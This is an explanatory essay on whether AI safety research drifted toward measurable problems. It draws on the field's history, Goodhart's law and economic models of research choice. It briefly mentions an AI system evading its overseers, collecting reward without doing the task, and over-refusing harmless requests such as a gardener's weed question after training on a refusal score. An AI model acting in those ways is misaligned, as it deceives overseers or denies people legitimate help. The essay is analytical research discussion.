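# Do Growing Research Fields Drift Toward Measurable Side Issues? The Case of AI Safety

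## What it means for a research field to drift

A research agenda is the set of questions a field works on and the share of effort each question gets. Agenda drift is a shift in those shares that does not come from new knowledge about which questions matter. Critics say this has happened in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI systems, including harm from misuse and loss of human control.

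According to the charge of drift, a few dozen people start a field to answer one hard question, how humans could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The field then grows a hundredfold. Nobody knows how to score an answer to the founding question, so most newcomers work on questions whose answers can be scored, such as how often a trick prompt gets a chatbot to break its rules. The scores improve every year, but the field makes little progress on the founding question. Wentworth (2024) made roughly this complaint about his own colleagues in *The Field of AI Alignment*. Many ethics researchers instead complain that AI safety itself has drawn attention away from harms people already suffer.

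### Where the two communities came from

Worry about increasingly capable machines is older than the field of AI safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Tech Policy Press) traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that such machines would bring machine dominance closer. A community formed around such ideas only in the early 2000s. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2023) traces that community to people interested in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom with bringing the subject to a wide public, and already uses "AI safety" as the umbrella term.

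Concern about advanced AI then attracted institutions and funding. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a Cambridge centre on existential risk in 2012, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that an open letter calling for such research drew over 8,000 signatures. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from causing side effects or from collecting its reward without doing the task. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) treats that paper as the point where philosophical concerns became a technical programme.

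AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what people intend. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the phrase to around 2016, when it referred to very advanced future systems. People now use it for almost any effort to make a chatbot follow instructions.

AI safety research grew late and fast. In 2021, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues wrote in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that AI safety still had no independent conference. Large donations arrived in 2022. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted 34 safety papers at ten big conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Much of the work never went through universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem.

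AI ethics studies the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Fairness research is the part of it that defines, measures and reduces unequal treatment by algorithms. Dean and colleagues trace fairness research to data-mining researchers in the mid-2000s. Interest jumped after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software that courts used in pretrial detention decisions. A workshop at a machine-learning conference grew into the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer and colleagues, 2022) calls the central venue for this work. After 2020, ethics research grew roughly as fast as the conferences, making up 5 to 7 percent of papers by Silva and Oduro's count.

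The two communities rarely work together. In Roytburg and Miller's network of co-authors, 83 percent of collaborations stay within one camp or the other.

### Core problem according to whom

Theorists of advanced AI think the core problem is a system that is far more capable than people and has goals nobody chose. The theorist Nate Soares expects a system's abilities to generalise abruptly once it becomes generally capable, but its alignment to generalise much less well. Safety properties that held just before could then fail. People who believe this take little reassurance from the good behaviour of present chatbots, because they expect the failure to come later. Many theorists work on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, agency and reasoning in advanced systems.

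Empirical safety researchers expect dangerous systems to resemble the ones they can already run. They study what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs (interpretability), or attack a model to find its failures (red-teaming). Paul Christiano, whose writing did much to popularize this approach, argued that meaningful work is possible before we know what powerful AI will look like.

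Ethics researchers see the core problem as the harm that deployed systems are doing now to identifiable people. Silva and Oduro object to how safety researchers use the word "catastrophe" because whoever defines the term decides whose injuries count.

These groups can disagree about whether a result is progress. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to state falsehoods. A researcher worried about misinformation will welcome any method that reduces it, but one worried about AI takeover may not, because a better-informed system could also be better at evading its overseers.

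One response is to define the field more broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want the name to cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. On their definition, a researcher who moves from takeover scenarios to hiring algorithms has not left the field or even its centre. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, keep existential safety as a separate subject, but note that many of its principles have present-day counterparts in ordinary safety and ethics work. Anyone who uses the term "core problem" therefore needs to say whose view it reflects. The same applies to "side issue", which is one group's label for a question whose answer, in that group's view, would not solve the core problem.

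### The streetlight and the yardstick

The problem critics see is usually called the streetlight effect, which means searching where data or feedback is available instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man admits he lost them in the park, but says the light is better here. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke: I'm looking here because the light is better*, found a version in the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924 about a two-dollar bill lost on Atlantic Avenue.

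The man in the joke may be right to start looking under the light. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the keys are there and a 90 percent chance that they are in the park. If he searches the right place, he has a 90 percent chance of spotting them under the light but only a 5 percent chance in the dark park. His first search would then succeed 4.5 percent of the time in the park and 9 percent of the time under the light, so he should start there. If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are under the light falls to about 1 percent. Repeating the same search would succeed about 1 percent of the time, against roughly 5 percent in the park, so staying under the light would be a mistake.

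Researchers can find it harder to recognize a failed search than the man looking for his lost keys under a streetlight, who knows what his keys look like. If they study what is easy to measure, they will usually find something publishable, so they and their colleagues may never have to admit that they didn't find what they were looking for.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops measuring well when it is used as a target. For example, testers might count how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. At first, more refusals may well go with a more careful system. But if developers then train the chatbot on similar requests until it refuses anything that resembles them, including a gardener's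 question about killing weeds, the score rises without the system becoming more careful.

The refusal count is a proxy measure, which people use because they cannot measure what they care about directly. Safety research also depends on proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and choose as stand-ins for a goal they cannot yet test. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it, so even a well-chosen proxy task can stop tracking the goal. The law also applies to careers once committees hire and fund people by the number of papers they publish.

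### Four claims in one charge

The charge of drift bundles together four claims:

1. The mix of topics changed.
2. It moved toward what people can measure.
3. Growth caused the move.
4. What lost ground mattered more than what gained it.

Testing whether a field's mix of work has changed requires counting papers, people or money under a definition that stays fixed over the years. A falling share for the supposed core problem supports the claim that the field has drifted. A flat share counts against it, and so does a fall that disappears under a different definition of the field. Estimates for AI safety depend heavily on the definition. Silva and Oduro, using a narrow one, find that safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of conference papers between 2020 and 2025, while *Brainrot* (2026), using a broader one, reports a rise from about 9 percent in 2022 to 12 percent in 2025. The different starting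 years are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Conference counts also miss work that theorists post on web forums.

Showing that a field has moved toward measurable topics also requires measuring how easy each topic was to score before it grew. Popular topics attract benchmarks, which are standard tests that give different models comparable scores, so a topic may have become easy to score only after it grew. The claim gains support if the topics that already had benchmarks grew most, and loses support if the topics that grew most got their benchmarks afterwards or if conceptual work grew just as fast. Data from a single year cannot settle the question, even if many of that year's papers report automated scores.

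Growth is not the only possible cause of drift. Funders may have changed their priorities, companies may have hired for particular skills, or a new technology may have opened up new questions. The best evidence would come from comparing similar fields that grew at different speeds, or from an influx of people and money that was unrelated to the field's topics. The FTX Future Fund, which gave money to the AI safety community in 2022 and dissolved when its parent company went bankrupt, is a poor test because it chose which projects to fund. Comparing newcomers with veterans would also help. If people who joined early switched topics at the same rate as everyone else, a change in the field's membership cannot fully explain the drift, though crowding might still have led veterans to switch.

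Counting how much work each question receives cannot show that the questions that lost attention mattered more. Evidence for that claim would be cases in which a neglected question later turned out to block progress, or in which results on a proxy task failed to carry over to the real one. Cases in which such results did carry over would be evidence against it. In AI safety, most of these tests cannot be run yet because the systems that theorists worry about do not exist. Even if a question is more important than all the others, there can be nothing useful for a thousandth researcher to do on it. Wentworth himself allows that his explanation of the shift is consistent with the easy problems being the right ones to work on.

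### Dilution, specialisation and learning

Dilution is a fall in a topic's share of a field's work because other topics grew, while work on the topic itself did not shrink. For example, a hypothetical field might publish 20 papers in its first year, 16 of them (80 percent) on its founding question. Fifteen years later, it might publish 2,000 papers, 120 of them (6 percent) on that question. The question's share has fallen, but the field now publishes seven and a half times as many papers on it per year.

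Two different histories could produce these numbers. The other 1,880 papers may come from statisticians and security specialists who would never have worked on the founding question, in which case it lost nobody. Or enough people may have joined the field for the founding question to write 600 papers a year on it, but four in five of them gave up after a year without results and moved to problems with measurable scores, which would also leave 120 papers. Both histories involve dilution, but effort moved away from the question only in the second, and that movement is what the critics have in mind. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking newcomers what they planned to work on, then checking what they did.

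Safety's share of papers can also fall because the total grows for reasons unrelated to safety. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the annual output of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, grew nearly eightfold between 2017 and 2025. A topic with a steady ten papers a year there would have lost almost seven eighths of its share.

Specialisation means breaking a hard problem into parts. From outside it can look just like drift, because each specialist works on something small and scorable. Scalable oversight, for example, is the attempt to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a test called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a model that knows more than the non-expert but less than an expert, and the expert then checks how well the supervision worked. Researchers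 hope that methods which pass will also work where no expert exists. This work is specialisation rather than drift if somebody can explain how the small result bears on that larger problem, and others go on to test the connection.

Learning is a change in a field's mix of work that happens because the world or the evidence changed. Nobody could study how large language models mislead their users before those models existed. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026), who joined OpenAI in 2021, recounts how Christiano took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have borne this out. If so, researchers who left theory for experiments on neural networks were at least partly following the evidence. Yet he also argues that safety researchers came to accept almost any argument for building stronger systems, and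 that their engineering work on language models differed little from what someone intent on raising capabilities would have done.

When a field changes direction because it has learned something, its researchers should be able to name the finding that changed their minds, and some of those who switch should have nothing to gain from it. In AI safety, learning is harder to tell from drift because large language models changed what researchers had reason to believe about future AI and, at the same time, gave them systems that were easy to experiment on and score.

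## Formal models of why researchers choose measurable problems

Several economists and two scientists who study cultural evolution have built models in which sensible people crowd into some kinds of work and neglect others that matter more. Most of the models address something other than research agendas, such as teachers' pay or sloppy statistics, so applying their results to a field like AI safety requires extra assumptions. Critics of drift also blame growth, but only some of the models include the size of the field.

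### Paying for countable work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought that teachers would stop teaching what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and good writing, and that a flat salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when a flat salary is better for the reason the opponents gave.

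In their model a worker divides effort between tasks, at a personal cost C, and an employer gets the benefit B. The employer cannot see the effort itself. She sees a noisy signal of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a commission, α, on each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, so a commission on a noisy signal is expensive: part of his pay now depends on luck, and he wants compensation for that. If only task 1 gives off a signal, the best commission is the one that maximises

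B − C − ½rσ₁²α₁²

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² is the noise in the signal. The employer has to allow for the worker's response, which is to choose whatever effort suits him best.

Task 1 could be publishing benchmark results, and task 2 could be thinking about a problem that has no benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best commission on task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

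B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how the worker's cost rises with effort, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort he gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The denominator equals 1 when the signal has no noise and rises as noise increases, which lowers the commission.

Suppose the employer can count benchmark papers perfectly, an extra hour on them is worth 10, and that hour displaces half an hour of thinking. If an hour of thinking is worth 8, the best commission is 10 − 4 = 6. If it is worth 20, the best commission is zero, and if it is worth more than 20, the best commission is negative, so the employer does best to discourage papers. In all three cases, she sets the commission below 10 only because rewarding papers takes time away from thinking.

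The best commission depends on the sign of C₁₂. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and with a ratio of −½ and thinking worth 8, the best commission rises to 14. Empirical safety researchers in effect claim that C₁₂ is negative when they say that experiments on today's models teach them how to think about later ones. Theorists who complain of drift think the two kinds of work compete for the same hours, which would make C₁₂ positive.

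Holmstrom and Milgrom also study a more extreme case in which, apart from pay, the worker cares only about his total hours. He enjoys working up to a point, say 40 hours a week, and will split those hours however the employer asks. But if the employer pays even a small commission on the measured task, he earns most by spending all his hours on it. Suppose the value of the work is the square root of the product of the hours on each task. An even split of 40 hours is then worth 20. With the commission he may work 45 hours, but the value is zero because he spends none of them on the unmeasured task. Whenever the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best commission is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though the completion date is easy to check. The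 homeowner also wants care and good advice, which are much harder to put in a contract.

Besides weakening incentives, an employer can split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other the tasks that are easiest to monitor, and should tie pay strongly to output only for the second. A funder could copy this by paying theorists a fixed salary and judging experimenters by their results. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Building a good benchmark, for example, includes asking whether it measures anything worth measuring, and a funder can't easily assign that part to someone else.

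The larger difficulty in applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to science is that a research field has no employer in their sense, someone who sets pay with the whole job in mind and bears the loss when part of it goes undone. Journals, hiring committees and funders each reward what they can see. So the model explains why rewarding papers reduces effort on everything else, but not why anyone would keep rewarding papers so heavily.

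The model does not include field size. It has one worker, or two in the part about splitting jobs, so the unmeasured task would be neglected just as much in a field of 50 people as in one of 5,000.

### Crowding onto a known result

Researchers can also crowd together when nobody pays them a commission. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) shows how this can happen when everyone is rational and the available data are accurate.

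In their model, N researchers choose among K projects, where N is at least K. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff (L, M or H), with probabilities p, q and s. The researchers know these probabilities but not which project has which payoff. They choose in turn, seeing all earlier choices. At the end of the first period, everyone learns the payoff of every project tried. They then all choose again, and each researcher's total is the sum of the two payoffs. Researchers who choose the same project each receive its full payoff.

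If nobody knows anything at the start, all the projects look equally good, so the researchers spread out, because trying a new project gives them more to go on in the second period. By then they have tried everything and can all move to the best project. Now suppose that a medium project is public knowledge from the start. A researcher who explores something else gives up M minus the average payoff in the first period. In return she has a chance s of finding a high project and gaining H − M in the second. The loss exceeds the gain, and everyone takes the known project, when

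M > (pL + 2sH) / (2 − p − 2q)

The group as a whole would have been better off knowing nothing when

M < [(p + pᴷ)L + (s + 1 − (1 − s)ᴷ)H] / [2 − (1 − s)ᴷ + pᴷ − q]

Hoelzemann and colleagues say the streetlight effect arises when both inequalities hold.

In an example with five researchers and five projects, each project pays 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The inequalities then require the medium payoff M to be between 4 and about 5.63, which 5 satisfies. With no information about the projects, each researcher expects the average payoff of 3 in the first period. The chance that at least one of the five projects is a high one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and the best of the five has an expected value of about 7.97. Each researcher can take that project in the second period, for an expected total of about 10.97. If one medium project is known from the start, everyone takes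 it twice and earns 10, and nobody finds a high project.

Each researcher is acting sensibly by staying with the known project. A lone explorer would expect 3 in the first period. In the second, she would have a 20 percent chance of 10 and would otherwise fall back on 5, for an average of 6. Her expected total would be 9, compared with 10 if she stayed with the known project. Her exploring would raise the expected total of each of the other four from 10 to 11, because they could follow her to a high project if she found one. The group would gain 3 overall, but she would lose 1. If others were exploring, she would have even less reason to explore, since they might find the high project for her.

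Comparing 10 with 10.97 understates the damage. The 10.97 is an average over all sets of five projects, including sets with nothing good in them, while the 10 applies to a case where at least one project is certain to be medium. If one of the five projects is medium but nobody knows it, each researcher expects about 11.35, so that is the better figure to compare with 10.

With the other numbers fixed, this result occurs only when the best project is worth between about 8.9 and 12.5, which is a narrow range. Below that, the group does at least as well by staying with the known project. Above it, even a selfish researcher does better by exploring, so the herding stops. This makes it harder to use the model to explain drift in AI safety. Theorists who think the founding question decides whether humanity survives would value an answer far above this range, and the model's researchers would then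 explore. The model can still apply if an answer is worth much less to the person who finds it than to the world. A researcher might get a chair and some prizes for a discovery worth vastly more than that to everyone else. She would then herd as before, and the loss to the world would be much greater than in the example.

All projects in this model are also equally easy to measure. Researchers choose the medium project because its value is already known, but trying any other project once would reveal its value too. A year of work on agent foundations might not reveal how valuable that work is. This would make exploring even less attractive, but it would also weaken the argument that exploring benefits a researcher's colleagues.

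In the model, the effect of adding researchers depends on rivalry. In the basic version, a lone explorer among 1,000 researchers would lose 1 and give each of the other 999 an expected gain of 1, so she wouldn't explore. Growth therefore doesn't change behaviour, but it increases the benefit lost when nobody explores. Hoelzemann and colleagues then add rivalry by limiting how many people can profit from one project. If the limit is three, three of the five researchers take the known medium project and the other two explore, with a 36 percent chance that at least one of them finds a high project. With a sixth researcher, three people explore and the chance rises to about 49 percent. In this version, a growing field searches more widely, which is the opposite of what critics of drift expect.

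Science is probably closer to the basic version of the model. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite Hill and Stein's finding that follow-up projects get about 79 percent as many citations as similar projects that came first, so latecomers to a popular topic still do fairly well. Hoelzemann and colleagues also tested the model on student volunteers and on research into disease genes, and found less crowding where rivalry was stronger.

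### Selection without intent

The people in these two models work out what is best for them, whereas the scientists in *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) never cheat or adjust their methods to help their careers. The community's methods still get worse, because labs that publish more get copied more. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations without any individual giraffe stretching its own.

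The model has 100 labs. Each lab has a level of effort between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are, and a level of power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Rigour takes time. The chance that a lab starts a new study in a given time step is

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

Rigour also prevents mistakes. The chance that a lab reports an effect that isn't there is

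power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

From these rules it is easy to work out how different labs would do over 100 time steps if they tested only new hypotheses and had a power of 0.8:

| Effort | Studies started | False-positive rate | Findings published | True findings among them |
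|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 80 | 27% | 26 | 6 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 8 |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It makes more true discoveries, 8 compared with 5, but it also publishes 60 false findings, and readers cannot tell the true from the false.

In the simulation, a lab occasionally closes and a new one replaces it, copying an existing lab's methods with small random changes. Labs with more publications and other credit are more likely to be copied. All the labs start with an effort of 75. Over time, methods deteriorate and the share of false discoveries rises. Replication attempts slow the decline but don't stop it, even though a lab whose finding fails to replicate loses 100 times the credit it earned from publishing it.

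Smaldino and McElreath also gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24, with no trend over the period. This supports their claim that decades of advice about sample sizes changed little. The lack of a trend doesn't match the decline in their simulated labs, although real labs may already have been close to the bottom in 1960.

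In this model, labs choose how carefully to test a hypothesis, but they all draw new hypotheses from the same pool, so topics don't compete. Still, the argument requires only that labs differ, that the differences affect who gets hired and copied, and that new labs inherit them. Differences in topic seem to meet all three conditions, since some topics produce more papers a year than others and students often continue working on their supervisor's topic. Wentworth's account of alignment research is an informal argument of this kind. Selection among topics might even face fewer checks than selection among methods, because a failed replication can expose a careless lab, but there is no standard test for whether a careful paper addressed a relevant question.

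If selection causes drift, the mix of topics changes through who gets jobs and who trains the next generation, even if no researcher switches topic. A study of careers would then find few people switching and a large gap between the topics of those hired early and those hired late. If researchers are responding to rewards, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, or following a known result, as in Hoelzemann and colleagues', those hired early should switch too.

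Smaldino and McElreath fix the number of labs at 100, so a new lab can open only when an old one closes. In a growing field, new labs can open without others closing. Labs that publish little could then survive and even multiply slowly while their share of the field shrinks, which would be dilution as defined earlier. The model does not show whether growth would speed up or slow the change in methods.

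### Hard and soft economics

Akerlof (2020) argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* that economics rewards "hard" research and penalises "soft" research, so economists ignore important problems that are difficult to approach in a "hard" way. In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Sins of Omission*, he identified the accepted approach as simple models and statistical analysis. He complained that defining the field this way draws attention to problems that are easy to pursue, and called the result a "dangerous multi-tasking problem".

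This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's mechanism, with hard research as the measured task and soft research as the unmeasured one. Akerlof argues it in prose, without a new formal model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer would notice the neglected task and weaken the reward for the measured one, but Akerlof thinks the economics profession has kept its rewards as they are. He therefore asks journals and promotion committees to become much more tolerant of other methods. One plausible reason for their reluctance is that committee members got their positions by doing hard research well.

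In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) argue that the same bias keeps economists out of longtermist research, which studies how present actions affect the very long-term future. They see an overly rigid preference for hard methods as the main barrier, because most longtermist questions require qualitative or interdisciplinary work. Their case is closer to AI safety than Akerlof's, since longtermist questions also concern events that nobody can yet observe.

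Akerlof and the Noys both rely on a judgement about importance that doesn't come from the field's own rewards. An economist who thinks the soft topics are neglected because nobody has found a way to make progress on them will conclude from the same journals that effort is allocated sensibly. The formal models avoid this problem only because their builders specify the value of each project. In a real field, people disagree about those values, as theorists, empirical safety researchers and ethics researchers do.

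The bias also doesn't depend on a field's size. A small field that gave its best jobs to the most precise work would have the same blind spots as a large one.

### Credit for being first

Philosophers of science have built models with the opposite result. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its scientists among rival approaches to the same problem when one looks more promising than the others. If every scientist joined that one, the rest would go untried, and the community would have no alternative if it failed. Kitcher showed that scientists who want personal credit can spread themselves across the approaches better than scientists who care only about backing the most promising one.

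The reason is crowding. Suppose that an approach has a 60 percent chance of success once enough people are working on it, and that ten people are. If each has an equal chance of being the one who gets there, each has a 6 percent chance of the credit. A rival approach with a 10 percent chance of success for a lone worker is worse for the community as its only bet, but it's better for the eleventh person, and also for any of the ten who cares to move. (This ignores the possibility that both approaches succeed.)

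In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that it makes sense to give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if someone else does equally good work a week later. His reason was that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so the custom ties a scientist's reward to what society gets from the work.

In models like these, growth spreads researchers across more approaches. With 100 people on the favourite approach instead of ten, each has a 0.6 percent chance of getting the credit, so an approach that gives a lone researcher a 1 percent chance becomes worth trying. Hoelzemann and colleagues got a similar result when they made their projects rival. A critic who says that growth pushes researchers onto the same few topics has to explain what outweighs this incentive to avoid crowded ones.

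The best explanation is probably that researchers can get credit for solving a problem first only if others can tell when it has been solved. Kitcher's model assumes this, since its scientists compete to solve a problem whose solution everyone will recognise. Researchers can get credit for being first to publish a new attack on a chatbot or to top a benchmark, but not for being first to answer the founding question of AI safety if nobody can tell whether it has been answered. Competition for credit should therefore spread people across many different measurable questions without drawing more of them to the unmeasurable ones. A field could become much more varied and still drift toward measurable side issues in the way critics describe.

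### How growth could matter

Critics of drift usually link growth to topic choice in one of three ways. Evaluators in a large field can't read everything, so they count papers. Newcomers bring methods from their old fields. And more people compete for each job. The models support some of these links much more strongly than others.

The first link is plausible. A committee with ten applicants who have five papers each could read all 50. With 300 applicants and 20 papers each, it would have 6,000 to read. Smaldino and McElreath quote a scientist who had served on several search committees and couldn't remember anybody looking at the candidates' papers. They also cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. This increase doesn't show that committees had stopped reading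 papers, or that growth in the field was the reason.

None of the models here shows that growth leads evaluators to rely on paper counts, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests the opposite. In their model, the harder it is to judge one task, the weaker the reward for competing tasks should be. If growth makes conceptual work harder to judge, an employer who cared about the whole field would give less weight to paper counts. For the critics to be right, evaluators must want something other than the good of the whole field, perhaps a ranking they can produce quickly and defend to the people they reject. That is a reasonable guess about committees, but the model would need it as an added assumption.

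The link through newcomers is the least developed. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, every new lab learns its methods from a lab already in the community, and Hoelzemann and colleagues' researchers have no habits or training. Neither model includes people who arrive from a neighbouring field with ten years' practice in running benchmarks. If such newcomers caused drift by choosing what they already know how to do, their work would look much the same before and after joining. Changing the rewards would then do little to reduce the drift, and retraining might help more. Some newcomers may also bring the very method needed for the founding question, a possibility the critics' version leaves out.

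Competition is the best modelled of the three, and its effect depends on what researchers compete for. In the models of Kitcher, Strevens, and Hoelzemann and colleagues, they compete for credit on a particular project, and adding researchers widens the search. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, jobs go to whoever publishes most, so the methods that produce papers fastest spread. But Smaldino and McElreath never vary the number of competing labs, so the claim that growth strengthens this selection goes beyond their model.

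Growth also raises competition only if the number of people rises faster than the number of places. According to an article from the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy think tank, the economist James Heckman has complained that the economics profession keeps growing while the number of papers in its five leading journals stays the same. In machine learning, by contrast, conferences such as ICML have expanded a lot, so a safety researcher there faces stiffer competition than before only if submissions have grown even faster.

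## Experiments and natural experiments on the choice of research problems

In Hoelzemann and colleagues' model, knowing about a fairly good project can stop a group from finding a better one. They tested this by paying volunteers to play the model as a game, and then looked for the same pattern in forty years of genetics research. Other researchers have studied the people who judge research proposals, because scientists who want to explore usually need outside funding.

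### A game about gems

In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment through the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics, in which 180 people recruited from a pool of students played an online game. Each player saw five mountains, each hiding one gem. A gem had a 60 percent chance of being a topaz, a 20 percent chance of being a ruby and a 20 percent chance of being a diamond. In one version of the payoffs, a topaz was worth €1, a ruby €6 and a diamond €11.

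Groups of five followed the model's rules. They chose mountains in turn, saw what the chosen mountains held, chose again and kept the value of both gems. The basic version had no rivalry. The players couldn't talk to each other. Each person played 20 rounds, with the groups reshuffled every five rounds. One round, picked at random, counted toward their pay.

In some rounds the players began with no information, and in others they could see from the start what one of the mountains held. These are the averages over 480 rounds of the basic version:

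| Shown at the start | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Groups that found a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| A topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| A ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| A diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that showing players a ruby cut the group's earnings by about 5 percent and its chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Showing them a topaz had no significant effect on either. In an earlier version of the paper, they had put the loss of earnings at 17 percent and the loss of discoveries at 54 percent, so the effect on discoveries looks more stable than the effect on earnings.

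The loss of earnings was small partly because a diamond was never worth as much as two rubies. The loss also came late. Groups that saw a ruby earned about €4.80 more than uninformed groups in the first period and about €8 less in the second. Anyone who stopped the game halfway would have concluded that the information helped, and a funder who judges a field by its early results could make the same mistake.

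The players explored more than the model predicts. With these payoffs, a selfish player who doesn't mind risk should take the ruby both times, so no group should find a diamond, but nearly half of the groups did. Attitudes to risk explain some of this. The quarter of players who disliked risk least, as measured by a separate paid task, were 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to pass up the ruby in the first period. Practice didn't seem to matter, since players were no more likely to explore in later rounds.

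Hoelzemann and colleagues also ran two versions with rivalry, with 30 players in each. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, showing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 percentage points and discoveries by about 24, though the estimate for discoveries was weakly significant. When only one player could profit, the ruby made no difference to exploration or discoveries, because everyone had to spread out anyway.

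### Genes that are easy to study in mice

Scientists looking for the genetic cause of a disease face a similar choice, but among more than 19,000 genes instead of five mountains. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. Much of the later work followed that lead, but the cause was another gene, ABCA1, which scientists identified only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, early studies found only weak links, so researchers kept looking and found the responsible gene in 1991. The two diseases had a similar number of publications.

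To see whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores each gene-disease pair by the strength of the evidence linking the two. They called the top 10 percent of scores breakthroughs, the next 30 percent medium and the rest low. They then sorted diseases by the highest-scoring gene that scientists had found between 1980 and 2000, and followed the diseases to 2019.

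In their headline result, with a reported sample of 3,864 diseases, those with a medium gene early on were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than those with only low genes, and a breakthrough took about 2.8 years longer. The effects are smaller in the main analysis of the same revision, which covers 4,760 diseases, at 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. The headline figures match those from a check restricted to diseases with more than 25 publications.

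Neither set of figures shows that the medium gene caused the delay. Diseases with a medium gene early on might be harder, perhaps because no single gene matters much. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore needed something that pushed scientists toward medium genes for reasons unrelated to how hard the disease was, and they used the laboratory mouse.

Many human genes have a counterpart in mice, inherited from a common ancestor. Scientists can study these genes more cheaply, so they tend to study them first. Human genes with a mouse counterpart entered the literature 2.6 years earlier than others and were about 27 percent more likely to have been studied before 2000. The share of these genes that happen to be medium varies by disease. Tangier disease has 27 candidate genes with a mouse counterpart, of which 7 (26 percent) are medium, while Gardner syndrome has 23, of which 2 (9 percent) are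 medium.

Hoelzemann and colleagues calculated this percentage for every disease. Where it was 10 points higher, the chance that the best early find was a medium gene was about 7 points higher. They then compared later breakthroughs using only the differences in early finds that the mouse percentage predicted. If convenience alone had led scientists to a medium gene, and breakthroughs were still rarer, the medium gene would be the likely cause.

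Breakthroughs were 60 percentage points less common and took 15.9 years longer. These figures are so large partly because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had their breakthrough by 2000. They support the direction of the effect but are a poor estimate of its size.

The mouse percentage also has two problems. First, if more of the convenient genes are medium, fewer of them may be breakthroughs, so scientists could find fewer breakthroughs even if nobody got distracted. Second, DisGeNET adds 0.2 to a gene's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when there is evidence from rodents. Having a mouse counterpart can therefore help move a gene from low to medium, so the supposed cause can affect the measurement itself.

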